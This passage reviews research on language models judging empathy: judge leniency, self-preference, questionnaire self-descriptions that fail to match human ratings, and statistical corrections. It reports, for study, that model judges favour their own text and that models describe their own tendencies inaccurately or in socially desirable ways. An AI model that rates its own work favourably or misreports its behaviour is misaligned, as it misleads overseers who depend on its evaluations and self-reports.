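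Researchers have proposed two main reasons a model might favour its own text. One is that the model recognises the text as its own. Panickssery and colleagues studied the link between recognition and favouring in 2024, but *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* points out that their work did not include a comparison with human judges. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much of the favouring was undeserved.

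The other is familiarity. The models in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* favoured their own answers without being told which ones these were, and the paper suggests that they may prefer any text they would have been likely to write. The usual measure of this is perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. For a text of *N* words,

perplexity = exp[−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(word | the words before it)]

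where *p* is the probability that the model assigned to each word. (Models actually work with pieces of words.) A reply that opens by thanking the person for sharing and saying how hard it must be would have low perplexity for most chatbots, whoever wrote it.

If familiarity is the cause, self-preference and leniency are harder to separate than the formula above implies. Models' supportive replies follow much the same template, so another model's reply may be nearly as familiar to a judge as its own. The judge would then overrate both, and comparing them would show almost no self-preference. To detect the effect, a study would need to compare the judge's own replies with unfamiliar human replies of equal quality. Ansari and colleagues' medical rankings fit familiarity better than recognition, since telling the judges who had written each answer didn't make them favour their own more.

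None of these studies of self-preference seems to have tested empathy. The direct evidence on empathy is Yao and colleagues' scores for two models and the excluded scores in Badawi and colleagues' appendix, and both sets are near the top of the scale. As a rough comparison, the judges in Badawi and colleagues' study were lenient about empathy by 15 to 20% of the scale's range, while self-preference in Yao and colleagues' and Ansari and colleagues' studies was 2 to 4%. Self-preference would have to be several times stronger to matter as much as leniency.

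### Where the leniency might come from

Leniency describes what the judges do without explaining it. Researchers have established the pattern fairly well, but the explanations for it are mostly conjecture.

Stock phrases are the most obvious possible cause of the overrating. Nearly every model reply paraphrases and validates, and Badawi and colleagues instructed their judges to reserve a 5 for replies that are "deeply empathic" and fully acknowledge and validate the user's feelings. A judge can check for acknowledgement and validation by looking for familiar phrases, but depth is harder to check, so the judge may give a 5 once it has found the phrases. This fits Kumar and colleagues' study, in which Gemini was good at finding validation but bad at noticing when a supporter dismissed someone's feelings.

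But people like the template too, so this explanation works only if models give more credit for it than people do. The only direct support for this is *HEART*'s observation about generic messages, which comes without numbers. Stock phrases also can't easily explain why o3-mini overrated the therapists' short replies by almost a point. A proper test would add the same generic warm sentence to half of a set of replies and check whether the models' scores rise more than people's. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) describes a related test of "sentiment bias", in which the tone of an answer is cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. That test doesn't settle the question, because an answer can be cheerful without being empathic.

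Some evidence suggests that familiarity causes self-preference in other tasks, but nobody seems to have tested whether it makes judges lenient about empathy. If it were the main cause, judges should overrate model replies more than human replies of the same quality. The o3-mini scores lean that way, but Badawi and colleagues' scores lean the other way, with the original replies overrated by about 1.0 point and the models' replies by 0.6. Neither comparison is fair, because the model replies were better, which left less room to overrate them.

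Training could explain why different companies' models make similar mistakes. Developers train chatbots to write replies that people prefer, and people prefer warm ones. A model rewarded for producing certain features might also treat them as signs of quality when it judges replies. Since companies train their models in similar ways, and sometimes on each other's output, the judges would then share a preference for these features that goes beyond people's own. This would explain the high agreement between models in *HEART*, but it is a conjecture. To test it, researchers could have the same model judge a set of replies before and after this training. *Beyond the Surface* makes what it calls an initial attempt to reduce self-preference by changing the training data and the style of the answers, but it does not try to reduce leniency about empathy.

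Finally, some of the gap may come from who the human raters were. Badawi and colleagues, Vu and colleagues, and Kamber and colleagues all compared the models with clinicians or people with clinical training, who may expect more from a supportive reply than most readers do. Kumar and colleagues' crowd workers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions, and their ratings were also higher than the models', so a model that rates more leniently than a therapist could still be stricter than the public.

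The recipients of the support may also rate empathy more like the crowd workers than like the experts. Kumar and colleagues had recipients' ratings for one of the four sets of conversations. On six of nine questions, the crowd workers agreed with the recipients better than the experts did (a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11). Kumar and colleagues warn that the recipients and crowd workers might both have given high ratings out of politeness, which would make their views look more alike than they are. Even so, the experts agreed so little with the recipients that a judge trained to match the experts exactly would still be poor at predicting whether the recipients felt understood.

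## Do models' descriptions of their own empathy match how people see them?

Models' descriptions of their own empathy probably don't closely match how people see them, although nobody seems to have tested this directly. The nearest evidence comes from questionnaires about other tendencies, where models' answers hardly predict how people rate their behaviour. Models tend to overrate the empathy of particular answers, yet they score far below people on a well-known empathy questionnaire. Those scores are too odd to show that models underrate their own empathy.

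### A score of 14 out of 64

Williams and Rosman (2025), in *Heartificial Intelligence*, gave 11 language models the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, which Spreng, McKinnon and colleagues published for people in 2009. Respondents rate how often each of 16 statements is true of them, from "never" (0) to "always" (4). Most of the statements are about emotional reactions to others, such as feeling concern for people who are less fortunate. Eight describe a lack of empathy, such as getting irritated when someone cries, and are scored in reverse, so "never" earns 4 points. Totals run from 0 to 64.

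| Respondents | Average score |
|---|---|
| Psychology students, women | 44.6 |
| Psychology students, men | 44.5 |
| GPT-4o | 14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12 |
| Llama 2 13B | 9 |
| Gemma 7B | 6 |
| Falcon 7B | 1 |
| Copilot, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, Phi-2, TinyLlama | 0 |

A model that consistently denied having feelings would score much higher than 14. If it answered "never" to all 16 statements, it would get 0 points for the eight empathic ones and 8 × 4 = 32 for the eight unempathic ones. Any respondent who gives the same answer *c* to every statement scores 8*c* + 8(4 − *c*) = 32, and random answers also average 32.

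To score 0, a model would have to claim that it never enjoys making other people feel better and is always irritated when someone cries. Five models are unlikely to have done this. More likely, refusals and unusable answers were counted as zero, or the eight unempathic statements weren't reverse-scored. Refusals could easily produce GPT-4o's score of 14. A model would get that score if it declined 12 of the questions and averaged 3.5 on the other four, and the score would then mostly reflect how often it declined to answer. If the unempathic statements weren't reverse-scored, the models' scores aren't comparable with the students'.

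Suppose a later study fixed the scoring and found that GPT-4o consistently denies having feelings. This still wouldn't show that GPT-4o underrates its perceived empathy, because most of the statements are about what the respondent feels, and readers rate how the words come across. Clinical experts rated GPT-4o's replies highly for empathy in Badawi and colleagues' study, and that is compatible with GPT-4o having no feelings and reporting none. (A few of the statements do describe behaviour, such as changing the subject when a friend brings up a problem. A model's answers to those could be checked against its conversations.)

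Williams and Rosman conclude that models are strong in cognitive empathy and weak in affective empathy. However, they measured cognitive empathy with tests that have right answers, and affective empathy only with the questionnaire, which asks models about themselves. On one of the cognitive tests, which asks what emotion a person in a given situation would feel, GPT-4o got 80% right and psychology students at the University of Sydney got 71%. The contrast might therefore be between answering questions about other people and answering questions about oneself. Giving the same models a questionnaire that covers both kinds of empathy, and counting refusals separately, would help to show whether the contrast comes from the kind of empathy or the kind of question.

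### Twenty-five models describe themselves

A model's answers to a questionnaire may not match its behaviour because the questionnaire was written for people. Contreras tried to rule out this explanation by writing 300 new items about things that language models do, such as refusing harmless requests, adding disclaimers, apologising and giving more detail than the user wanted. In 240 of the items, the model rates its agreement with a statement from 1 to 5. The other 60 describe a situation and offer four possible responses. The 25 models that answered the new questionnaire came from 17 developers and included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

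Contreras then used factor analysis to find groups of statements where models that scored high on one tended to score high on the others. This left 100 statements in five groups, or factors: Responsiveness, Deference, Guardedness, Boldness and Verbosity. A model's self-description on each factor is its average score on the statements in that factor.

To see how the models behave in practice, Contreras wrote 20 prompts in the style of ordinary users and ran each five times on every model, which produced 2,500 responses. The prompts included a question about how many litter boxes two cats need and a request for a Mother's Day card. On the Prolific platform, 151 people rated 300 of the responses. Three model judges rated all 2,500, except those from their own company's models. People and judges rated how far they agreed with the same five statements, one for each factor. The statement for Guardedness,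 for example, was that the AI "held back from fully engaging with what was asked".

Each model then had three scores per factor: its self-description, its average human rating and its average rating from the judges. These are the correlations across the 25 models:

| Factor | Self-description and people | Self-description and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
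| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The average correlation between models' self-descriptions and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. People and judges agreed with each other much better, so the models differ in ways that outsiders can see, but the models' self-descriptions don't reflect those differences.

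Guardedness shows the mismatch most clearly. Human ratings were more reliable for it than for any other factor, so noise is unlikely to explain the correlation of −0.14 between models' self-descriptions and human ratings. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model (0.32 standard deviations below the mean), but people rated it 1.92 standard deviations above the mean. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as 1.98 standard deviations less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

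The models' self-descriptions matched people's views best on verbosity, though the margin of error includes zero. Even there, these self-descriptions had a correlation of only 0.12 with the average number of words in a response.

When Contreras split the 30 runs into two halves, the models' scores in one half correlated with those in the other at 0.965 or higher on every factor. The models' inaccurate descriptions of themselves were evidently consistent rather than random.

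The models' self-descriptions were stable only while the format stayed the same. Contreras wrote both statements and situations for each of 12 tendencies, such as apologising or hedging. The two formats should rank the models in roughly the same order if each model has a settled view of its own tendencies, but the average correlation between the formats was −0.07. A developer asking which of two models describes itself as more cautious could therefore get opposite answers from the two formats.

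### How close Responsiveness comes to empathy

None of the five factors is empathy. Responsiveness seems closest, because people and judges rated whether the AI responded to "the user's specific situation" instead of giving a generic answer. A reply that does this well could show cognitive empathy.

The statements behind the models' self-descriptions are further from empathy. None of the 29 statements on the Responsiveness scale is about understanding or sharing someone's feelings. They include statements about giving brief answers, following instructions to the letter, waiting for the user to ask follow-up questions, and keeping a professional tone when the user is casual. One is about not pointing out problems in work the user seems emotionally invested in, but it concerns honesty more than compassion.

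The scoring is also strange because all 29 statements count in reverse, so a model gets a high Responsiveness score by disagreeing with them, even though some nearly contradict each other. One statement describes treating the user's instructions as a starting point and another describes following them exactly, and rejecting either one raises the score. Gemma 3 27B had the lowest score, 1.49, so its average answer was about 4.5 on the five-point agreement scale. The scale may therefore partly measure how readily a model agrees with any statement. Contreras acknowledges that a habit of agreeing may make the scales look more consistent than they are.

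The statements closest to emotional support ended up in the Deference factor. They are about building rapport, encouraging users who are struggling with a hard problem and showing enthusiasm for what they share. They are reverse-scored, so a model that claims to be warm gets a lower Deference score. But people who rated Deference judged whether the AI deferred to the user instead of offering its own judgment. No one rated whether the responses were warm, so we can't tell from the study whether a model that claims to be encouraging seems encouraging.

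The prompts would have made empathy hard to test anyway. The most emotional ones come from a parent who has found unfamiliar pills in a teenager's backpack and from someone whose friend is having a very hard time. Both ask for information, and none of the 20 users is mainly looking for comfort. The correlation of 0.18 is therefore useful evidence about how well models describe their behaviour in general, but only indirect evidence about how well they describe their empathy.

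### Why checking against model judges can mislead

In Contreras's data, models' self-descriptions on a questionnaire had a correlation of only 0.18 with people's ratings of how responsive the models were. This was despite a correlation of 0.53 between the self-descriptions and model judges' ratings, and 0.59 between the judges' ratings and people's. A company that relied on those two higher correlations because human ratings are expensive might reasonably, but mistakenly, think it had validated the questionnaire as a way to predict how responsive people will find its models.

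This can happen because correlations don't carry over from one pair to the next. Let *a* be the correlation between self-descriptions and judges, and *b* the correlation between judges and people. The correlation between self-descriptions and people can then be anywhere in the range

*ab* ± √[(1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)]

With *a* = 0.53 and *b* = 0.59, the correlation between the questionnaire and human ratings could be anywhere from −0.37 to almost 1 (0.31 ± 0.68). The two results are compatible with a questionnaire that predicts human ratings almost perfectly and with one whose scores tend to fall as human ratings rise.

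The prediction would be safer if all three measures reflected one underlying quality and otherwise differed only by unrelated errors. The correlation between self-descriptions and people's ratings should then be at least *ab*, or about 0.3. A lower correlation suggests that self-descriptions and judges' ratings share something that people's ratings don't. Contreras suggests that this could be a standard, learned in training, of what a helpful assistant sounds like. Models that have learned it would describe themselves in those terms and, as judges, reward responses that fit. Length and formatting don't seem to be the cause, because the correlation between self-descriptions and judges' ratings rose to 0.67 when Contreras controlled for them and for exclamation marks.

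The same thing could happen with empathy, where the risk may be greater. Model judges already rate empathy leniently, possibly because they overrate stock phrases. If training also teaches models to describe themselves as caring, their self-descriptions could agree with the judges' ratings even though people see less empathy. This is a guess, since no study has made the comparison for empathy.

Agreement among several judges wouldn't reveal the problem either. Judges who share a mistaken standard will agree with each other because they share it.

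### What 25 models can and can't establish

The evidence that judges and self-descriptions share something that people lack is weak. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 had a p-value of 0.042, which would not be significant after correcting for testing five factors. The observed value was 0.14 below the minimum expected from a single underlying quality, but the 95% confidence interval for this shortfall includes zero. An earlier version of the paper reported a firmer result, but Contreras found that some statements had been scored in the wrong direction. After the correction, the pattern was weaker and only suggestive.

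Noise in the human ratings exaggerates the gap between self-descriptions' correlation with the judges' scores (0.53) and with the human averages (0.18). People rated only 300 of the responses, so their averages are less reliable than they would be over all 2,500. Contreras puts the reliability of the human Responsiveness averages at 0.47. If self-descriptions tracked people's underlying opinions as well as they tracked the judges' scores, their expected correlation with these noisy averages would be about 0.53 × √0.47 ≈ 0.36. Noise could therefore account for around half of the gap.

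With only 25 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant. The interval for the correlation between Responsiveness and human ratings runs from −0.21 to 0.46, so self-descriptions could be useless or moderately informative. Contreras estimates that a study would need about 50 models for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.40. The effective sample is also smaller than 25 because some of the models are closely related, and ten of the 25 come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

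Narrowing the data to the most relevant prompts doesn't help. On the four prompts meant to bring out Responsiveness, the correlation between self-descriptions and human ratings was −0.42. This could be pure noise rather than evidence that models are systematically wrong about themselves, because the human averages for those prompts had a reliability of about zero.

The average correlation across all five factors is more precise than any single correlation. Its upper limit is 0.18, so these self-descriptions are not generally a good guide to how people see the models. They could still be a good guide for one particular trait, and empathy wasn't among the traits studied.

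### Do models give the advice that they claim to give?

One large study that included empathy, *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), compared what 25 models say about their advice with the advice they give. The researchers started from published questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. The empathy statements came from four of these questionnaires, including the Toronto questionnaire.

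Since a chatbot may have no feelings to report, the researchers turned the statements into recommendations, which avoids the problem of models denying that they have feelings. For example, a statement about trying to put oneself in someone's shoes when upset with them became a recommendation that an upset person try this. The researchers dropped statements that couldn't become advice, such as one about being able to tell when people are lying.

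They then had a model write short dilemmas for each recommendation, with one action that follows it and one that goes against it. Three people checked every dilemma, and ten others chose the action they preferred. After the checks, 2,357 dilemmas remained. Each of the 25 models answered every dilemma 20 times and had to recommend one of the two actions in no more than two sentences. Another model recorded which action each answer recommended.

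For the comparison with self-descriptions, Taubenfeld and colleagues used only dilemmas on which fewer than 70% of people agreed. When nearly everyone prefers one action, a model might recommend it just because it is the accepted answer, regardless of the model's usual tendency.

Taubenfeld and colleagues found that models' self-descriptions often failed to predict which models would show more of a trait in their advice. The relationship was even weaker when they included all the dilemmas. In the example they describe, impulsiveness, every model rated itself below the midpoint of the seven-point scale, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. They plot empathy alongside the other traits but don't quantify its mismatch, so the study supports a general distrust of self-descriptions better than any specific claim about empathy.

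The impulsiveness result is weaker evidence against the models' self-descriptions than it seems. An agreement rating of 3 out of 7 and a 55% rate of impulsive advice are on different scales, and there is no established way to convert one to the other. The people who chose between these actions were also divided, and someone can sincerely believe in thinking before acting and still recommend the quicker option in a close case. The failure to predict the order of the models is stronger evidence, because comparing orders doesn't require matching the scales.

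Taubenfeld and colleagues also compared statements within each model. If a model agrees with one recommendation more than another, it should follow that one more often in the matching dilemmas. The relationship was inconsistent, and for several traits it was negative. They take this as a sign that there is no dependable relationship, and don't claim that models reliably do the opposite of what they say.

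The study measures whether a model advises users to act empathically towards someone else, not whether the users feel understood, so even a perfect match would not have shown that models know how empathic they seem. For example, a user might ask whether to help a friend study or get enough sleep before an exam. The study's version of putting yourself in another's shoes favours helping the friend, but an exhausted user might feel better understood by a reply that recommends sleep.

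More empathic advice isn't necessarily better. When people chose between the actions in the empathy dilemmas, they picked the empathic one only 42% of the time. A model that always recommended the empathic action would seem very empathic by this measure but would often disagree with most people.

### Other tests of self-description

Other research suggests something similar. Zou and colleagues (2024) instructed chatbots to take on different personalities, had people talk to them, and compared the chatbots' questionnaire answers with those people's impressions. The correlation was weak, according to Taubenfeld and colleagues' summary. This design is closer to the question of perceived empathy than any test based on advice, because the raters had talked to the chatbots.

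*The Personality Illusion* (2025) compared models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour on psychological tasks. The two were related in the direction that research on people would predict 45 to 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The tasks measured behaviour such as risk-taking and telling users what they want to hear, so this is again evidence about self-description in general, not empathy specifically.

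Serapio-García and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on the other side. They instructed models to adopt particular personalities and, according to Contreras's review of the literature, found that the text the models then wrote changed in the expected way. But this doesn't show that a model without such an instruction can describe itself accurately, which is what a user wants when asking "How empathic are you?"

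Contreras's review also gives reasons to expect models' self-descriptions to be inaccurate. In some studies, reordering the options or rewording the question changed a model's personality profile. In another, models' answers became more socially desirable as a questionnaire went on, by up to 1.2 standard deviations, and the shift was larger in more capable models. Empathy is a very desirable trait, so the same model might claim to be supportive when a statement is about behaviour but deny having feelings when it is about emotion.

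### Does a model have anything private to report?

A model that answers a questionnaire in a fresh conversation can't see its earlier conversations. Its answers could come from text about AI systems in its training data, from training in how to present itself, or from some internal information about how it tends to behave. Only the internal information would give it privileged access to its own tendencies.

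The best-known evidence for privileged access comes from *Looking Inward*, which trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first one's, using examples of the first model's behaviour. The first model's predictions were more accurate, even though both models had learned from the same examples. But this advantage appeared only on simple tasks, such as predicting a feature of a short answer, and not on more complex ones. Predicting how empathic people will find a model across many conversations is much more complex.

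Song and colleagues' standard for introspection compares a self-report with a third party's judgment, and the same comparison could be used to test questionnaires. A second model could read a sample of the first model's replies and fill in the questionnaire on its behalf. If the second model's answers predict human ratings at least as well as the first model's own answers do, there is no reason to think the first model drew on information only it had.

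Contreras's results come fairly close to this test. The judges, outsiders who had read the models' responses, gave ratings that correlated with people's at 0.51 on average, compared with 0.09 for the models' self-descriptions. The comparison favours the judges because they rated the responses directly, using the same five statements that people used, while the models answered general questions. It therefore can't show that models lack private information about their tendencies, only that any they have didn't make their self-descriptions useful here.

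### People are not much better

People also seem to judge their own empathy poorly, which makes models' inaccuracy look less bad by comparison. In a meta-analysis of 85 studies, Murphy and Lilienfeld (2019) compared how good people said they were at understanding others with how well they did on tests of it. Self-reports explained only about 1% of the variance in performance, a correlation of about 0.1.

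*Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) reports a similar result for writing. Its 968 participants offered support in text conversations, and their empathy as a personality trait explained at most 0.4% of the variance in how empathically they communicated, a correlation of no more than about 0.06. However, a language model scored the communication, which could have lowered the correlation if the model gave higher scores for stock phrases that empathic people use no more often than other people do.

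Doctors often have to show empathy, and their patients are well placed to judge it. Bernardo and colleagues (2018) found that physicians' ratings of their own empathy did not correlate with their patients' ratings. We would expect this from Barrett-Lennard's phases, since a doctor can feel a great deal for a patient without conveying it.

The correlation of 0.18 between models' self-descriptions and human ratings isn't unusually low compared with these figures. But the studies measure different things, and the human results are based on far more people than the 25 models behind this correlation.

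Personality research cited by Contreras finds that people's self-descriptions agree best with other people's impressions when a trait is easy to observe and has little bearing on whether someone is a good person. This is true of talkativeness but not of empathy. Verbosity fits the same pattern in models, but Guardedness doesn't, because the models misjudged it even though outsiders could observe it well. Contreras suggests that training may lead models to describe themselves as careful regardless of how careful they are. If so, training that encourages models to sound caring could similarly affect how they describe their own empathy.

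## Can self-ratings be corrected to match human ratings?

Self-ratings can be partly corrected to match human ratings. If a model's self-ratings are too high by a steady amount, a small set of human ratings is enough to correct their average. Correcting how they rank answers is much harder, because arithmetic can't recover differences between answers that the self-ratings don't reflect. The remedies below run from those that correct only the average to those that might improve the ranking.

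### Subtracting the gap and refitting the scale

The simplest correction is to have people rate some of the answers, calculate the mean gap between the self-ratings and the human ratings, and subtract it from every self-rating. This shift makes Model A's ratings match the human ratings exactly, because Model A rated every answer 0.8 above its human score. Model B gave every answer a 3.0, so its ratings would still all be the same after any shift.

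A shift also fails when the model squeezes or stretches the scale. Suppose people give three answers a 2, a 3 and a 4, and the model gives them 4.0, 4.5 and 5.0. The model's differences are half as large as people's, so no single subtraction fits all three. Linear regression handles this by fitting a line:

corrected rating = *h̄* + *b* × (*sᵢ* − *s̄*), with *b* = *r* × *SD*(*h*) / *SD*(*s*)

The averages *h̄* and *s̄*, the correlation *r* and the standard deviations (*SD*) come from the answers that people rated. In the example, *b* is 2 and the corrected ratings are exactly 2, 3 and 4.

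A regression line with a positive slope never changes the order of the answers. A negative slope reverses the order, so regression would fix Model C's backwards ratings, but few real models are likely to be wrong so consistently. If the correlation is weak, the slope is shallow and the corrected ratings cluster around the human average. Those are the best predictions a line can make from poor information, but they don't help a hospital choose between drafts.

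In Badawi and colleagues' data, where GPT-4o scored other writers' replies, subtracting the mean gap reduces its typical error for a single reply from 1.18 points to 0.85, and regression reduces it only slightly further, to 0.84. Giving every reply the experts' average score, without using GPT-4o at all, would produce a typical error of 0.98. Regression also turns a 5 from GPT-4o, its top score, into a little over 4. That is the highest possible corrected score, so the corrected scores could not be used to identify the replies that experts found excellent.

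### Estimating an average from a small human sample

A hospital may often need only the average empathy rating that people would give the model's answers. Estimating that average takes far fewer human ratings than getting an accurate score for every answer.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general method for this kind of problem. It combines many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements. For averages, it is the same as an older technique from survey research called the difference estimator:

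estimated human mean = mean self-rating of all answers + mean of (human rating − self-rating) in the sample

Suppose a hospital's model rates 1,000 of its own answers at 4.5 out of 5 on average. The hospital picks 50 of them at random and has people rate those too. For those 50, the human ratings are 0.7 lower on average than the model's, so the estimated average human rating for all 1,000 answers is 4.5 − 0.7 = 3.8.

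The 95% interval around this estimate is

± 1.96 × √(*σ*²(difference)/*n* + *σ*²(self)/*N*)

where *n* is 50, *N* is 1,000 and each *σ* is a standard deviation. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.9 and the self-ratings one of 0.5, this is 1.96 × √(0.0162 + 0.00025) ≈ 0.25. People would therefore probably rate the answers between 3.55 and 4.05 on average.

Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 50 human ratings, so collecting another 10,000 self-ratings would barely narrow the interval. Narrowing it to ±0.10 would take more than 300 human ratings. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for planning the sample size.

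The self-ratings may also add little precision. The hospital could average the 50 human ratings alone. If those ratings have a standard deviation of 1.1, the interval is ±0.30, and using the self-ratings narrows it modestly. If the standard deviation is 0.9, the interval is ±0.25, and using the self-ratings doesn't narrow it at all.

A refined version gives the self-ratings a weight, *λ*:

estimated human mean = mean human rating in the sample + *λ* × (mean self-rating of all answers − mean self-rating in the sample)

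With *λ* at 1 this is the original method, and with *λ* at 0 it uses only the human ratings. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed *λ*, even if the self-ratings are biased. When there are many more self-ratings than human ratings, the best *λ* is almost the same as the regression slope *b*. With that *λ*, an estimate using *n* human ratings is about as precise as one using *n*/(1 − *r*²) human ratings alone. If the correlation *r* is 0.50, about what GPT-4o achieved on single replies in Badawi and colleagues' data, 50 human ratings give the same precision as about 67 would alone.

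*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the weighted version is certain to improve on the human ratings alone only in large samples, although its inventors wrote that it always does. In a small sample, the error in estimating the weight can outweigh the benefit. For the weighted version to help when ratings are normally distributed, the correlation has to be higher than 1/√(*n* − 2), which is 0.14 for 50 human ratings and 0.28 for 15. Estimating the weight and the average from the same ratings also tends to make the interval too narrow. The hospital can avoid this by splitting the sample in half and using each half to set the weight for the other, but the required correlation with 50 ratings then rises to 0.21. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 human labels for its software and cites evidence that the method can do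 worse than human ratings alone when there are very few labels.

The same approach works for yes-or-no labels, the case covered in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). A hospital could use it to estimate what share of answers people would consider warm enough to send, but not to identify which answers those are.

The correction and its interval both depend on choosing the 50 answers at random. If staff pick answers that patients complained about, the correction will be too large for the rest. The interval also doesn't account for how strict or generous the raters are, so it would be just as narrow if the same two strict people rated all 50.

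### Telling the judge to be strict

Shifting every self-rating by the same amount can't separate two answers that both got a 5. Instructions that make high scores rarer might separate them, because the model has to rescore the answers and can use more of the scale.

*MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) tried such instructions on simulated therapy. One model played a patient, another played the clinician, and a third judged the whole conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria. The instructions told the judge to give 5s rarely and 6s very rarely, and to score most conversations between 2 and 4. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the average scores of 12 clinician models ranged from 2.16 to 3.83, well below the maximum of 6.

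Pombal and colleagues didn't test Claude without the instructions, so their result doesn't show that the instructions made it more accurate. They also chose Claude over GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro because its scores were distributed most like the human ones, so the choice of judge may have contributed as much as the wording. When Gemini was the judge, apparently with the same instructions saying that high scores are rare, it still gave some models averages above 5 on individual criteria.

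Instructions can change scores. Adding a penalty for long-winded turns lowered the 12 models' average score from 3.21 to 2.78. But lower scores aren't necessarily more accurate, and a model that follows a scoring quota will underrate a set of very good answers.

Four psychologists scored 60 conversations by GPT-5 Chat, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. Five of these then served as examples for the judge, Claude. The main measure was how often two raters agreed about which of two models did better with the same patient. Claude agreed with the psychologists' average 67% of the time. Individual psychologists agreed with the average of the other three 59 to 68% of the time, so overall Claude did about as well as a psychologist.

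Of the five criteria, the closest to empathy is probably "Assessment & Response", which includes understanding the patient's emotions and attuning to them. Claude's agreement fell to 52% on this criterion, compared with 55 to 70% for the psychologists. On the criterion for the therapeutic relationship, which includes warmth, Claude did better than any of the psychologists (61% against 45 to 59%). Tied scores complicate these percentages, and the sample is small. The good overall figure doesn't establish that Claude can rank conversations by empathy. Claude also wrote none of the 60 conversations, so this wasn't a test of self-ratings.

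### Fine-tuning on human ratings

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples. If the examples are texts with human ratings, the model could in principle learn what people respond to and so improve both the order and the overall level of its ratings.

In *Talk, Listen, Connect* (Roshanaei, Rezapour and Seif El-Nasr, 2025), crowd workers read transcripts of students describing the best and worst events of their lives, and rated from 1 to 5 how much empathy they felt for the storyteller. GPT-4o answered the same question, and its ratings averaged 3.62, compared with 3.23 for people. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on 80 of the stories, first with the human ratings alone, then with details about each reader added, such as gender and how similar the reader's own experience was to the storyteller's. They also tried adding such details to the prompt, one at a time.

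| Version of GPT-4o | Overrating, in standard deviations | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Original, told the reader's similarity | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned on stories and ratings | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Fine-tuned with readers' details too | −0.01 | 0.22 |
| The same, told the reader's similarity | 0.05 | 0.35 |

Fine-tuning with the readers' details removed the mean gap almost completely, and Roshanaei and colleagues describe the result as near-complete alignment in the overall distribution. But the correlation didn't improve. Subtracting 0.39 from every rating would also have closed the mean gap and left the correlation unchanged, without any training. The correlation rose when the prompt described the reader's empathic traits or similarity to the storyteller. Similarity helped most, raising the correlation to 0.35 whether or not the model had been fine-tuned.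 That prompt moved the original model's mean rating further from the human mean, but shifting every rating by a constant could have corrected this.

The results for cognitive empathy are starker. Fine-tuning reduced the overrating from 1.29 to 0.47 standard deviations, while the correlation stayed at 0.02.

Eighty stories is a small training set, and a larger one might teach a model more about the order. The correlations also appear to use single readers' ratings, which are noisy enough that even a perfect model's correlation would be well below 1. The task also differs from self-rating, since people wrote all the stories and readers rated their empathy for the storyteller, not the empathy in a reply. It is therefore still unclear whether fine-tuning would help a model rate its own replies.

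### Asking models from other developers

Another option is to replace the model's own score with the average score from several other models. This removes self-preference, at least if none of them is closely related to the model being rated. It also averages out errors that those models don't share.

*MindEval* wasn't a test of panels, but it used three judges from different developers, each of which also took a turn as the clinician. These are the average scores on the scale from 1 to 6:

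| Clinician | Claude as judge | GPT-5 as judge | Gemini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.68 | 4.16 | 4.86 |
| GPT-5 | 3.60 | 4.24 | 3.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.83 | 4.12 | 4.79 |

GPT-5's own scores placed it first among the 12 models, but Claude's placed it fourth and Gemini's placed it eighth. A hospital using GPT-5's self-ratings would therefore have reason to get ratings from another source too. Pombal and colleagues did not find that Gemini favoured itself in this way, as its own scores ranked it slightly lower than Claude's did.

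Leaving out each model's own score creates a new problem, because a different panel then rates each clinician. Averaged over all three judges, Claude and Gemini are nearly tied at 4.23 and 4.25. Without self-ratings, Claude leads by 4.51 to 3.98. Most of that lead comes from the difference in panels, because dropping self-ratings removes Claude's strictest judge and Gemini's most generous one.

Gemini's scores also vary about twice as much as Claude's or GPT-5's across the nine clinicians that didn't serve as judges. If we first rescale the three judges' scores to have the same average and spread on those nine, Claude's lead over Gemini almost disappears. So a panel's scores need the shift and regression corrections too.

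A panel is much less useful against leniency. If each judge's errors have variance *v* and any two judges' errors have correlation *c*, the errors of a panel of *k* judges have variance

*v* × [*c* + (1 − *c*)/*k*]

With *c* at 0.5, averaging removes at most half of the error variance, however many judges are used. The judges in *HEART* agreed with each other more than with people, which is some reason to expect shared errors. Averaging also doesn't reduce a bias that all the judges share. Badawi and colleagues' four judges came from three developers and all overrated empathy, so a panel of them would overrate it by 0.69 points. A panel therefore corrects self-preference well but not leniency, which seems to be the bigger problem.

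### Asking about something other than empathy

A regression can change how the replies are ranked only if it uses more than one self-rating per reply. For example, a model could answer three different questions about each reply, with the weight of each answer fitted to human ratings. The combined score may rank the replies better than any single answer does.

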